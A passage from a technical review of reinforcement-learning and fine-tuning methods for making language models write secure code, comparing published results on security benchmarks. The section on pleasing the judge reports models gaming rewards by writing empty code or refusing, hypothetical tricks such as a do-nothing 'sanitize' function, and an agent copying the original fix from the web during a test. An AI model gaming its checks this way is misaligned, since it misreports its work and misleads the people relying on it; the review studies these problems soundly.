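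With these rewards, an insecure program has a negative advantage only if the mean is above 0.5, which happens when the group has more than twice as many secure programs as failing ones. The number of insecure programs makes no difference. Training may therefore encourage insecure code early on, when many attempts fail, and start to discourage it later.

A developer can change this by lowering the reward for insecure code. For the group of two secure, four insecure and two failing programs, the advantages would be:

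| Reward for working but insecure code | Secure and working | Working but insecure | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.15 | +0.23 | −1.61 |
| 0 | +1.61 | −0.23 | −1.15 |
| −0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If insecure code receives a reward of −0.5, the same as broken code, training discourages it whenever the group contains a secure program. But the model would learn nothing from a group without any secure programs, not even how to make the code work. Below −0.5, the model would earn more for a broken program than for an insecure one. Partial credit for insecure code that works therefore makes sense while the model rarely produces working code, and a developer could reduce it as failures become less common.

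If a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The insecure programs in the group with six secure ones would get −1.73 whether their reward was 0.5, 0.9 or −10.

### Static analysers as the source of reward

A static analyser is an obvious source of reward because it can check any program without task-specific tests. However, it can only penalise mistakes that the tasks give the model a chance to make. A small pilot in *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) illustrates this. It used PPO to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems. Functional performance counted for 60% of the reward and the Python analyser Bandit for the other 40%. When each version of the model was tested on 20 problems, Bandit found no issues in any program, before or after training.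 If the programs written during training were similar, the security part of the reward was constant and couldn't favour one program over another. Competition problems mostly involve reading input and printing an answer, so they give the model little opportunity to introduce an SQL injection vulnerability.

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used insecure programs to find more suitable tasks. They gathered 91,974 programs from vulnerability records, existing data sets and a language model. Amazon's analyser CodeGuru confirmed a vulnerability in only 7,288 (7.9%). A language model then turned the confirmed programs into about 69,000 requests. Some requests describe a feature that is easy to implement insecurely, some supply the harmless first part of a program and ask for the rest, and others ask for changes to already vulnerable code.

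PurpCode first fine-tunes a model to reason about security rules before it writes code, then trains it with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, using the CodeGuru analyser to check the model's code. Starting CodeGuru separately for each program was far too slow, so Liu and colleagues combined many programs into what looked like a single project. This let CodeGuru check thousands of programs in less than a minute.

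At first, a program earned a reward of 1 if CodeGuru found no problem and 0 otherwise. The model learned to leave out code, since an answer without code has no vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues changed the rule so that only answers containing secure code earned 1, while refusals earned 0.8. They still rewarded refusals because the model should refuse malicious requests.

Whether the 0.8 reward for a refusal encourages refusing depends on the other responses in the group. In a group of eight with two refusals, each refusal gets an advantage of −1.73 if the other six responses are secure programs and +1.73 if they are insecure. The model can therefore still learn to refuse the tasks that are hardest for it to do securely. PurpCode counteracts this with other training tasks that reward working code and helpful answers to security questions. This seems to have worked, because the trained model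 refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

The table shows results for a version with 14 billion parameters. The first three tests measure the share of answers counted as secure, and the last measures the secure-and-correct rate.

| Test | Checked with | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
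| Attacks by rival teams | CodeGuru | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python only | Running the code, and CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

CodeLMSec uses CodeQL rather than CodeGuru, so the improvement there shows that the model did more than learn CodeGuru's quirks. But reinforcement learning didn't change the result on CWEval, the only one of the four tests that also checks whether the code works. CWEval's reported scores are all multiples of four, which suggests that it has only about 25 tasks, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed.

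### Combining an analyser with functional tests

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem that Liu and colleagues had. In early experiments that rewarded only security, the model wrote empty programs or nothing but comments. The paper's method, REAL, averages two scores. The first is 1 if a vulnerability detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and the second is the share of functional tests the program passes. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

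Yao and colleagues built their own detector, which covers 18 CWEs. For SQL injection, it traces user input through the program and reports any path that reaches a database command without a recognised safeguard. The detector is stricter than most analysers, which try to avoid false alarms. Yao and colleagues wanted to catch more flaws during training, even if the model had to write code that was easier to analyse.

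They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with each half of the reward separately. SecCodePLT+ has 164 test tasks covering many weaknesses, and SafeSQL has 85 on database queries.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Passes detector | Both | SafeSQL: works | Passes detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Functional tests only | 78.1% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
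| Detector only | 34.2% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on functional tests alone almost eliminated secure database queries. The share of SafeSQL programs that passed the detector fell from 88.2% to 5.9%. The tests did not reward the model for keeping user input separate from the command, and inserting it directly may have been the easier way to get the right result. This is direct evidence that training for working code can make security worse.

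Training with the combined reward lost very little on either measure. In an example from the smallest model, security also improved first, as the model switched to safe queries while its code still wrongly joined two conditions with "and" instead of "or". It corrected the logic later in training. Supervised fine-tuning on secure solutions to the training tasks produced more working programs on SecCodePLT+ (86.6%), but only 46.3% of programs both worked and passed the detector.

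Yao and colleagues also compared the detector with security tests as the source of reward. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model scored 61.6% when trained with the detector and 31.7% when trained with the tests. This comparison isn't fair, because the same detector also graded the results. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, raises this objection to REAL's evaluation as a whole. Training with the detector also produced more working code (75.6% against 63.4%), and that measure doesn't depend on the detector.

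### A judge trained on labelled programs

Analysers have rules for a limited number of weaknesses, and many can't handle C code that doesn't compile. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the analyser with a language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. The method, SecCoderX, uses collections of labelled programs twice.

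The first use of the vulnerable programs is to create tasks. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a vulnerable program and suggests several kinds of software in which similar code might occur. For each kind, it then writes a task, in a randomly chosen programming language, that could easily lead a programmer to make the same mistake. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs.

The second use is to train the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters. It first learns from examples in which GPT-4.1 explains what a program does, which weaknesses it might have and whether it has them. GRPO then rewards the judge for verdicts that match the labels. Every task comes from a program with a known CWE, so the judge is told which weakness to look for.

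The researchers tested the judge on four sets of labelled programs. On average, it caught 81.2% of the vulnerable programs, and 59.4% of the programs it called vulnerable really were. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 67.9, slightly better than GPT-4.1's 66.3. Without the name of the weakness, the judge's F1 score fell to 64.0.

If half the programs in a test are vulnerable, as in a collection of pairs, an F1 score of 67.9 is only slightly better than the 66.7 a judge would get by flagging every program. Such a judge would catch all the vulnerable programs and be right half the time. At that proportion, SecCoderX's judge would flag more than half of the secure programs. A judge this unreliable can still be useful in training, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of groups. Consistent errors don't, so if the judge always flags a certain safe way of writing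 a query, the model will learn to avoid it.

Writing functional tests for 24,000 tasks would have cost too much. SecCoderX instead compares each new program with the one the original model wrote for the same task. Its reward has four parts:

- 2 points if the judge doesn't find the weakness
- 1 point if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise
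- the product of those two scores, multiplied by 1 plus the structural similarity of the programs (between 0 and 1)
- 1 point for correct formatting

A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 2 + 1 + 3.6 + 1 = 7.6. An insecure one of the same length scores 2. An empty program with correct formatting scores 2 − 2 − 4 + 1 = −3, so writing nothing now scores worse than writing an insecure program. But the reward doesn't test whether the code works correctly, so a program with the right length and structure could compute the wrong result and still get the full reward.

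Wu and colleagues tested SecCoderX on three models. Their main measure counts the secure programs and weights each by how well it works. Averaged over two benchmarks, it rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points, which is the roughly 10% relative improvement the paper reports. One benchmark uses another language model to judge whether the code works. On CWEval, which runs tests, two models improved by 3.9 and 1.4 points, while CodeLlama-7B fell by 0.9 points.

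In the researchers' ablation, removing the judge's reward lowered the average share of secure programs by 6.0 points, and removing the reward for length lowered it by 5.7 points. The researchers suspect that the length limit keeps the model close to its original program, which makes a small repair easier to find.

### Running the program and attacking it

Tests that run the code avoid many of these errors because they check what the program does. But they take more work, since somebody has to prepare a working environment and an attack for every task. SecureVibe had 760 such tasks available. In the 560 from AutoBaxBench, an agent builds the server side of a web application. In the 200 from PatchEval-Gen, it adds a feature to an existing project where programmers once made a security mistake.

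Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of planning, writing and testing secure code. They then applied either reinforcement learning with the rewards described above or a method that uses hints. "Secure" here refers to the secure-and-correct rate.

| Model | PatchEval-Gen: works | Secure | AutoBaxBench: works | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
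| Fine-tuned | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| Or then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Nearly all the improvement on AutoBaxBench came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 1.7 points there and 1.3 on PatchEval-Gen, little more than the variation between repeated runs. The model had probably trained on these test tasks, although the paper describes them as held out, because the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sets together include all 760 tasks. BaxBench is a cleaner test because it shares no tasks with the training sets. The version with reinforcement learning did best there, and SecureVibe improved the secure-and-correct rate by 6.9 points over the original model. Wang and colleagues also report gains on weaknesses missing from the training data.

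The AutoBaxBench results fit the worked example. After fine-tuning, about 32% of attempts were secure and working, and 52% failed. A typical group therefore had far fewer than twice as many secure programs as failures, so the rewards would have reinforced its insecure programs. During reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure rose from 15.5% to 17.1%, as expected from the arithmetic. However, the rise is small enough to be chance, and the real groups varied a lot from task to task.

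### When the model rarely succeeds

During SecureVibe's reinforcement learning, about 30% of attempts on AutoBaxBench earned the full reward, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen. If every attempt on a benchmark had the same chance of success, about 6% of groups of eight attempts would contain no secure program on AutoBaxBench, and about 27% on PatchEval-Gen. The actual shares would be higher because failures concentrate on the hardest tasks. The model can still learn to write working code from these groups, but they contain no secure solution for it to learn from.

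Partial credit can help when even working code is rare. Sijwali and Saha gave a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also ran without an error and 0.6 if it also printed something. The remaining 0.4 depended on the tests it passed. Their best version wrote valid code for 12 of the 20 problems, compared with 9 before reinforcement learning, but two other versions did worse than before. Only one program passed any test. Partial credit for security is harder to design, because a program that blocks most attacks may still be easy to break into.

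SecureVibe's alternative is to give a second copy of the model extra information:

1. The student, which is the model in training, receives the ordinary task and writes a solution.
2. The teacher has the same weights but also receives hints about the vulnerability. It reads the student's solution and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.

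The student therefore gets detailed feedback even when all its attempts fail. Naming the CWE in the hint barely improved the security of the teacher's code. The hints that worked best described specific malicious inputs and how a secure program should respond to them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote these hints after seeing the security tests, so the method still needs someone to know the flaw in advance.

Hints did slightly better than reinforcement learning on PatchEval-Gen, where success was rare, and slightly worse on AutoBaxBench. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend hints when the model rarely succeeds and reinforcement learning when it often does. This is plausible, but the two methods were only about one point apart on each set. The share of working code on AutoBaxBench was also 4.1 points lower with hints than with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues think the hints sometimes made the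 model focus on security and neglect the feature itself.

### Rewarding individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage. If the only mistake in a 300-line program is one database query, training also discourages the other 299 lines. Over many attempts, the harmless lines should also appear in secure programs and the effects should partly cancel out, but this takes a lot of data. Supervised methods solve the problem with a loss mask, but that requires a secure version of the program to compare with, which usually isn't available in reinforcement learning.

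*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SRCode, a method that trains a code model with PPO and uses a much larger model, a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, as a teacher. The teacher marks the tokens in each generated program that belong to a secure practice, such as checking an array index, and each marked token receives a bonus of 0.2. The teacher also checks whether the program contains a vulnerability. If it does, a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws is divided equally among all the program's tokens.

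Quan and colleagues explain that vulnerabilities often result from something missing, such as a check the model never wrote. No token is responsible for the omission, and penalising a nearby one could discourage good code. SRCode therefore doesn't penalise specific tokens, but rewards those that make up the check when the model does write it.

The sizes of the two rewards may create a different problem. The paper limits the penalty to 0.2. If that limit applies to the whole program, as the formula suggests, a 200-token program with a serious flaw loses 0.001 per token, and the reward for a single marked token offsets the entire penalty. A model could then gain by adding protective code wherever possible, whether or not it removes the flaw. Quan and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and SRCode didn't lower the scores on general programming tests.

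They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different parts of the method and measured its secure-and-correct rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks:

| Training | Secure-and-correct rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% |
| PPO without token rewards, no fine-tuning | 26.9% |
| PPO with token rewards, no fine-tuning | 34.6% |

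Without token rewards, PPO made the model slightly worse, whether or not it was fine-tuned, but with them it improved the model. The differences are small in absolute terms. The scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 52, so the rise from 32.7% to 38.5% would be only three more tasks.

It's also unclear whether the benefit comes from rewarding the right tokens. The teacher supplies both the bonuses and the penalty, so removing the token rewards may have removed the teacher's feedback altogether. The paper is inconsistent about this, saying in one place that plain PPO had no explicit security objective and in another that it used security rewards for whole programs. A fairer comparison would keep the teacher and spread its bonus over the whole program.

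### Pleasing the judge without being secure

Reinforcement learning encourages whatever earns a high reward, including unforeseen ways around the scoring procedure. The simplest is to write nothing, which happened in both REAL and PurpCode. The remedies were to add functional tests, to require code in the answer, or, in SecCoderX, to penalise programs that are too short. Less obvious shortcuts may survive these changes, such as leaving out only the dangerous part of a feature when the functional tests don't cover it.

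Each kind of judge also misses some flaws. An analyser that recognises safeguards by name may accept a function called `sanitize` that does nothing. SecCoderX's judge looks for one weakness at a time, so a model could repair an SQL injection in a way that exposes files and still earn the full reward. Security tests try a limited number of attacks, and a program could pass by blocking the exact text used in them. None of these papers shows a model learning these tricks, but their experiments would often have missed them, because a judge that can't detect a flaw during training will miss it again when grading the final result.

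An agent with access to tools can also look up the answer. When Wang and colleagues tested SecureVibe on SusVibes, whose tasks come from real public projects, the agent often searched online for the original fix. A copied fix would pass every security test even if the agent could not write secure code for a new project. They therefore banned online retrieval through Git, the version-control system, during the test.

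## Do insecure examples add anything to training on secure code?

Insecure programs are hard to collect and label, so it matters whether they improve on training with secure programs alone. Training on secure programs already makes some insecure code less likely, since raising the probability of a 2048-bit key lowers that of a 1024-bit one. A fair test compares two training runs that use the same model, secure programs and security tests, where only one run also trains the model to avoid insecure programs. Few papers include this comparison, and whether insecure programs help depends heavily on the training method.

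### SafeCoder without its penalty

SafeCoder provides the cleanest test. It retrained two of its models without the unlikelihood loss, which penalises insecure tokens, but kept the secure half of every pair, the loss mask and the ordinary programming data. The table shows the share of generated code that was secure, with ordinary tuning for comparison.

| Training | StarCoder-1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
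| Ordinary tuning only | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| With secure programs | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| With secure programs and a penalty on insecure ones | 92.1% | 90.9% |

For StarCoder-1B, the secure programs add 24.1 of the 29.2 points gained, and the penalty adds the other 5.1. For Phi-2, the penalty adds 11.9 points, more than the secure programs do. (The paper's text gives this figure as 10.6, which is what Phi-2 lost in a different run without the mask, so the text may have used the wrong row of the table.) The penalty removed 39% of StarCoder's remaining insecure programs and 57% of Phi-2's. HumanEval scores changed by less than a point for both models, so the penalty did little harm to ordinary coding.

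However, the run without the penalty still depended on insecure programs. SafeCoder's mask marks the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs in a pair, so the insecure program helped locate the important part of the secure one. Removing the mask while keeping the penalty lowered StarCoder's score by 12.2 points, more than twice the drop from removing the penalty. He et al. didn't test removing both, which would have shown what the secure programs can do on their own.

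Chen and colleagues' tests of Tree-like Self-Play come closest to filling this gap. On SafeCoder's data, plain fine-tuning on the secure programs barely raised the share of CodeLlama-7B's output that was secure, while SafeCoder raised it by nearly 19 points. The insecure programs probably account for much of that difference, through both the mask and the penalty, but SafeCoder's training also included ordinary programming tasks.

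Both of SafeCoder's losses make the insecure token less likely, so the gain from adding the penalty may come simply from reducing that token's probability further. Giving the secure loss more weight might produce some of the same gain without any penalty.

### Preference pairs with and without a mask

In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the models first learned from DiSCo's secure programs. Further training on the pairs then brought in the insecure halves, using DPO, SimPO or the masked method, LPO. With four models and four sets of security tasks, there are 16 comparisons with fine-tuning alone:

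| Added after fine-tuning | Average change in insecure programs | Comparisons with fewer insecure programs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.3 points | 8 of 16 |
| SimPO | 0.0 points | 7 of 16 |
| LPO | −13.1 points | 15 of 16 |

Without a mask, the insecure programs made almost no difference. Yin and colleagues also saw almost no difference when they ran DPO after fine-tuning on secure programs. So it isn't enough to show a model the secure and insecure versions of a program and tell it which is better.

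The insecure programs' contribution to LPO's 13-point gain is harder to determine, because LPO both lowers the probability of the insecure tokens and concentrates on the secure tokens that replace them, which ordinary fine-tuning treats like any others. A run that trained only on the marked secure tokens would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. In SafeCoder, such training alone gave StarCoder-1B most of its improvement.

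The fine-tuned models in this comparison had already learned something from the insecure programs, because the explanations in their training data describe what was wrong with each insecure version. The 13 points are therefore the gain from applying LPO to a model already trained on a description of each mistake.

### Ablations that do not isolate the insecure programs

When Huang and colleagues removed DeepGuard's contrastive loss, which trains the analyser to score secure programs above insecure ones, Seed-Coder-8B's secure-and-correct rate fell from 80.7% to 59.1%, mostly because more of its programs didn't work. The share of programs that worked fell from 86.6% to 64.9%, while the secure share of working programs hardly changed, from 93.2% to 91.0%.

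Huang and colleagues suggest that the untrained analyser disrupted the model's writing because its unreliable scores still set the strength of the adjustment to the logits, between zero and full. That may not be the full explanation, because 82.6% of programs still worked when the researchers fixed the adjustment at half strength in the fully trained model. The run without the contrastive loss also kept the token tally, which DeepGuard builds from both secure and insecure programs.

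Training alone didn't make the model's code more secure, so any benefit DeepGuard gets from insecure programs depends on the adjustment it makes while generating code.

The main comparison in ProSec also can't show whether insecure examples add anything to training on secure code, because both sets of pairs it compares contain insecure programs. SecCoderX's test without the judge's reward can't show this either, because the reward both encourages secure attempts and discourages insecure ones, so removing it removes both signals.

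### SecPI: looking for weaknesses before writing code

The best case for doing without insecure programs is SecPI, which Wang and colleagues designed for reasoning models. These models can often avoid a weakness when told to think about security, but they don't usually think about it otherwise. SecPI tries to make this a habit:

1. The researchers took a tenth of KodCode, a public collection of about 487,000 programming problems. A language model listed the CWEs that a solution to each problem might contain, and the researchers kept the 1,327 problems with at least one.
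2. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, solved each problem once as the teacher. Its prompt told it to identify possible CWEs, write working code, and then make sure that the code contained none of the weaknesses it had identified.
3. The model in training, the student, received the same problems without these instructions. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to produce R1's reasoning, called a trace, followed by R1's code.

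After training, the student model goes through possible weaknesses even when the user doesn't mention security. In one test, QwQ 32B had to write a C function that reads a file from a given folder. The original model's code joined the folder and file names without checking them, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` could reach a file outside the folder. The trained model named path traversal in its reasoning and wrote code that resolved the full path and rejected any file outside the folder.

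The whole process cost less than $100. SecPI uses no penalty and needs no insecure programs, although the traces describe mistakes the code should avoid. The paper doesn't mention checking that R1's solutions were secure, and it lists better filtering as future work. Some of the 1,327 "secure" solutions may therefore contain flaws.

The table shows how often each model's programs were both secure and correct on CWEval, which runs every program. The middle column shows results for the original model with the step 2 instructions in its prompt. Models marked "D" had earlier been trained on R1's answers.

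| Model | Original | With instructions, no training | After SecPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

All four models improved, by 9.3 points on average. QwQ gained the most, 14 points, but simply instructing it to use the same kind of reasoning gave 12.5 of them. Training added more to the effect of instructions on BaxBench's web applications, where QwQ scored 18.4% with the instructions alone and 22.0% with SecPI. But training also lowered QwQ's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming, from 59.4% to 52.6%, while the instructions alone didn't change it.

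Much of the benefit seems to come from the habit of looking for weaknesses. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with KodCode problems that their filter had judged irrelevant to security, and QwQ's CWEval score still rose to 55.8%, about half of the original gain. With competitive-programming problems it scored 45.9%, slightly worse than before training. The researchers think the problems need to resemble practical software, with outside libraries, for the security reasoning to be worth learning.

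SecPI also needs a teacher that already reasons well about security. QwQ reached 56.8% when trained on its own traces, but didn't improve when trained on those of Qwen 32B-D.

### Why supplying the correct CWE made worse training data

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the teacher the correct CWEs for each problem. Models trained on the resulting traces did much worse than those trained with SecPI's usual instructions, even though an untrained model did better with the correct CWEs in its prompt than with any other prompt they tested.

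Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the teacher skipped the step the student most needed to learn, which is getting from an ordinary request to the relevant weakness. If the prompt says that a task involves path traversal, the teacher treats this as a requirement and starts on the fix. The student then trains on that trace without that information in its prompt, so it never learns to make the connection. It needs to do so on new tasks, because their prompts don't name the CWE. This is convincing, and the researchers give an example of such a trace, but they didn't test the explanation separately.

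It also suggests a limit to what secure-insecure pairs can teach. The RSA pair shows a model that a 2048-bit key is better than a 1024-bit one, but not how to notice that key length matters.

However, SecPI's results don't prove that a penalty is unnecessary. The only other trained model in the comparison is PurpCode, which was trained with reinforcement learning that discouraged insecure code. It scored 30.9% on CWEval, against 54.1% for Qwen 32B-D after SecPI. But PurpCode started from a model without built-in reasoning and was much weaker at ordinary programming, scoring 26.3% on LiveCodeBench against 55.3%. On BaxBench, PurpCode scored slightly higher, at 18.4% against 17.3%, although Qwen 32B-D had received extra training on tasks in BaxBench's format. Wang and colleagues left out SafeCoder and similar methods because their data contain no reasoning traces.

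### When secure solutions alone are not enough

SecureVibe, by a different team (Wang and colleagues), compared several kinds of fine-tuning data for a coding agent. Every training solution had passed functional and security tests. The team built the data from some of the tasks in PatchEval-Gen and AutoBaxBench and tested the agent on the rest. "Secure" is the secure-and-correct rate.

| Fine-tuning data | PatchEval-Gen: works | Secure | AutoBaxBench: works | Secure |
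|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| Simple mixture | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| Mixture with planning and testing | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |

Training on secure solutions alone lowered the secure-and-correct rate by 4.0 points on PatchEval-Gen and raised it by 9.5 points on AutoBaxBench. On PatchEval-Gen, the agent got more features to work, but the secure share of its working programs fell from 23% to 15%. On AutoBaxBench, that share rose only from 55% to 58%, so most of the gain came from finishing more tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to imitate how the features were built without becoming more aware of security. The PatchEval-Gen drop is only four tasks out of 100, averaged over three runs, so its size is uncertain, but there is no sign of an improvement there.

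The simple mixture combined solutions the agent wrote from the ordinary task description with solutions it wrote after being told about the vulnerability. This mixture did no better. The last recipe was about the same size but replaced some of these solutions with 95 planning examples, in which the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses from a feature's description, and 110 testing examples, in which it had to write a test for the vulnerability.

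These 205 examples made up 12% of the data, yet the new recipe beat the simple mixture by 2.7 points on PatchEval-Gen and 8.2 on AutoBaxBench. As with SecPI, practice at finding the weakness seems to help more than extra examples of code that doesn't have it. But on PatchEval-Gen the agent was still no better than before training, and the experiment can't separate the effects of planning and testing.

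This recipe also uses insecure programs, though not as negative examples. The researchers ran each test the agent wrote on a vulnerable and a secure version of the code, and kept the test only if its results differed between the two. Without the vulnerable version, they couldn't have known which tests were worth learning from.

### Learning from failures alone in mathematics

Research on mathematical reasoning offers an analogy. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split reinforcement learning into rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones. Training with only the penalty improved on the original model and often matched standard methods that use both. Training with only the reward improved the model's first answers but made its answers less varied, so it solved fewer problems when allowed many attempts.

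Their explanation is similar to the arithmetic of the unlikelihood loss. Penalising a wrong step moves its probability to other steps to which the model already gives high probability. If the model has learned enough mathematics, some of these steps lead to the right answer, so training doesn't need to supply it.

Penalising failures improves code security only if the model is already likely to write a secure alternative. StarCoder-1B wrote no secure programs for one JavaScript task before SafeCoder's training, so penalising its failures could have led it to write another insecure version. Mathematical answers are also easy to check, whereas an analyser may accept an empty program or miss a flaw. Zhu and colleagues penalised the model's own mistakes, while SafeCoder and LPO use collected programs that the model might never have written. The work by Zhu and colleagues makes it more plausible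 that failures provide useful information, but it doesn't show how much insecure programs add once a model has good secure examples.

### The missing comparison

SafeCoder's ablation is good evidence that penalizing insecure tokens can help, at least for small models that write code without reasoning first. The DPO results suggest that the same information is nearly useless when training spreads it over whole programs. For reasoning models, SecPI substantially improves security without any insecure programs, and nobody has shown that adding them would improve it further.

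A direct comparison would start from one reasoning model and one set of tasks, and train it in four ways:

- on secure programs alone
- on the same programs, with a mask to mark the tokens that matter
- with the mask and a penalty on the insecure tokens
- on SecPI's traces, which end in secure programs for the same tasks

A fifth version would add the penalty to SecPI's training, using insecure programs the model had written itself. If it did better than SecPI alone, insecure examples would be adding something that the habit of checking for weaknesses doesn't. All five versions would need the same amount of training, and the tests would need to run and attack the programs they write. None of the papers discussed here makes this comparison, so the choice between collecting insecure programs and generating better reasoning still has to be based on results from different models and tests.

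## Do the gains survive stricter tests, and what do they cost in working code?

Suppose a model writes 100 programs before security training and another 100 afterwards, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 60 | 40 |
| Work and are secure | 45 | 36 |
| Work but are insecure | 15 | 4 |
| Secure share of working programs | 75% | 90% |

The secure share has risen by 15 points, but the user gets nine fewer programs that both work and are secure. At a secure share of 90%, the model would have to write 50 working programs to match the original 45 secure ones. If a study reported only the secure share, this training would look like a success.

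Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed DeepGuard's KL term, which keeps the trained model's predictions close to the original's. The secure share of Seed-Coder-8B's working programs rose from 93.2% to 98.5%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 86.6% to 74.1%. As a result, the secure-and-correct rate fell from 80.7% to 73.0%.

### What the early tests missed

He et al. measured SafeCoder's security on 60 short tasks and its programming ability on HumanEval and MBPP. The security tasks had no functional tests, so a program could count as secure because it left out the database query it was supposed to make. HumanEval has functional tests, but its small puzzles rarely involve code that could be insecure. A model that writes broken code whenever a task involves security could therefore do well on both.

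Each security task also tested for only one weakness, so a program could pass a SQL injection task while writing users' passwords to a log file. The LPO paper used the same tasks but counted every problem found and added a second analyser. About twice as many of SafeCoder's programs failed its test as failed the one in Tree-like Self-Play.

Using the same analyser throughout is harder to correct for. SafeCoder used CodeQL both to confirm the fixes in its training data and to evaluate the trained models. If CodeQL can't recognise some unsafe way of building a query, programs that contain it can enter the training data as secure code. The model then learns to write them, and the test counts the results as secure. The trained model writes fewer of the flaws that CodeQL detects, but those it misses may be as common as before.

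An analyser can miss most of the flaws in a set of programs. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked by hand about 40 programs from a version of Mistral-7B trained with SVEN, and judged 21 of them vulnerable. Of the analysers, CodeQL had flagged only 2 of those 21, Bandit 3, and Bearer 9. Of the language models, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the 21 but also 18 of the 21 secure programs, and Llama 3.3-70B flagged every program.

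Some later studies use a second analyser. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) relies mainly on 41 CodeQL rules and describes the result as a proxy for security. It also tests its models on a benchmark that uses both CodeQL and SonarQube, to reduce the risk that its conclusions depend on one tool. Using both tools can catch flaws that one of them misses, but not flaws that both miss, and it doesn't show whether the code works.

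### Running and attacking the same program

CWEval, BaxBench and SusVibes avoid these problems by running each program to test both function and security. To test a file-sharing feature, for example, a benchmark might upload a file and check that the same file comes back. It could then request a file outside the shared folder and count the program as insecure if the program returns the contents. A program that does nothing would pass the security test but fail the functional one.

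These tests can also miss flaws, because they cover only the attacks included in the benchmark. Functional tests can reject correct programs. Dai and colleagues had a language model write the tests for one of their task sets, based on the outputs of a reference solution, and GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of those tasks. Some tasks were probably hard, but others may have had more than one valid answer.

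Wang and colleagues report that SecPI raised the secure share of working programs on BaxBench by an average of 23.3 points across four models, but raised the secure-and-correct rate by only 2.3 points. If the number of working programs had stayed the same, both figures could be right only if about 10% of programs worked. But at least 18% of QwQ 32B's programs worked, since its secure-and-correct rate was already 18%. Training therefore probably reduced the number of working web applications, although it slightly increased the number that were both working and secure.

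### The older methods under joint tests

Dai and colleagues applied four methods to five open models. SVEN and SafeCoder involve training. The other two methods, which don't, are Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding and PromSec, which keeps rewriting the prompt until an analyser finds no flaws in the code. The models wrote programs for two sets of more than 1,100 Python tasks each. A program counted as a success only if it passed every unit test and CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found no flaws in it.

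On BigCodeBench, a set of ordinary programming tasks that use many libraries, every method except constrained decoding substantially lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct. On the other set, nearly all the methods failed to raise that share. Constrained decoding had an advantage because the researchers chose its restrictions after seeing which flaws the original model had produced.

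To find out why, Dai and colleagues looked at BigCodeBench tasks that the original model had solved with a working, secure program. The table shows how often the trained model's program for the same task still had no detected flaws but no longer worked.

| Model | After SVEN | After SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 69% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 59% | 28% |
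| Mistral-7B | 72% | 84% |
| StarCoder-1B | 68% | 53% |

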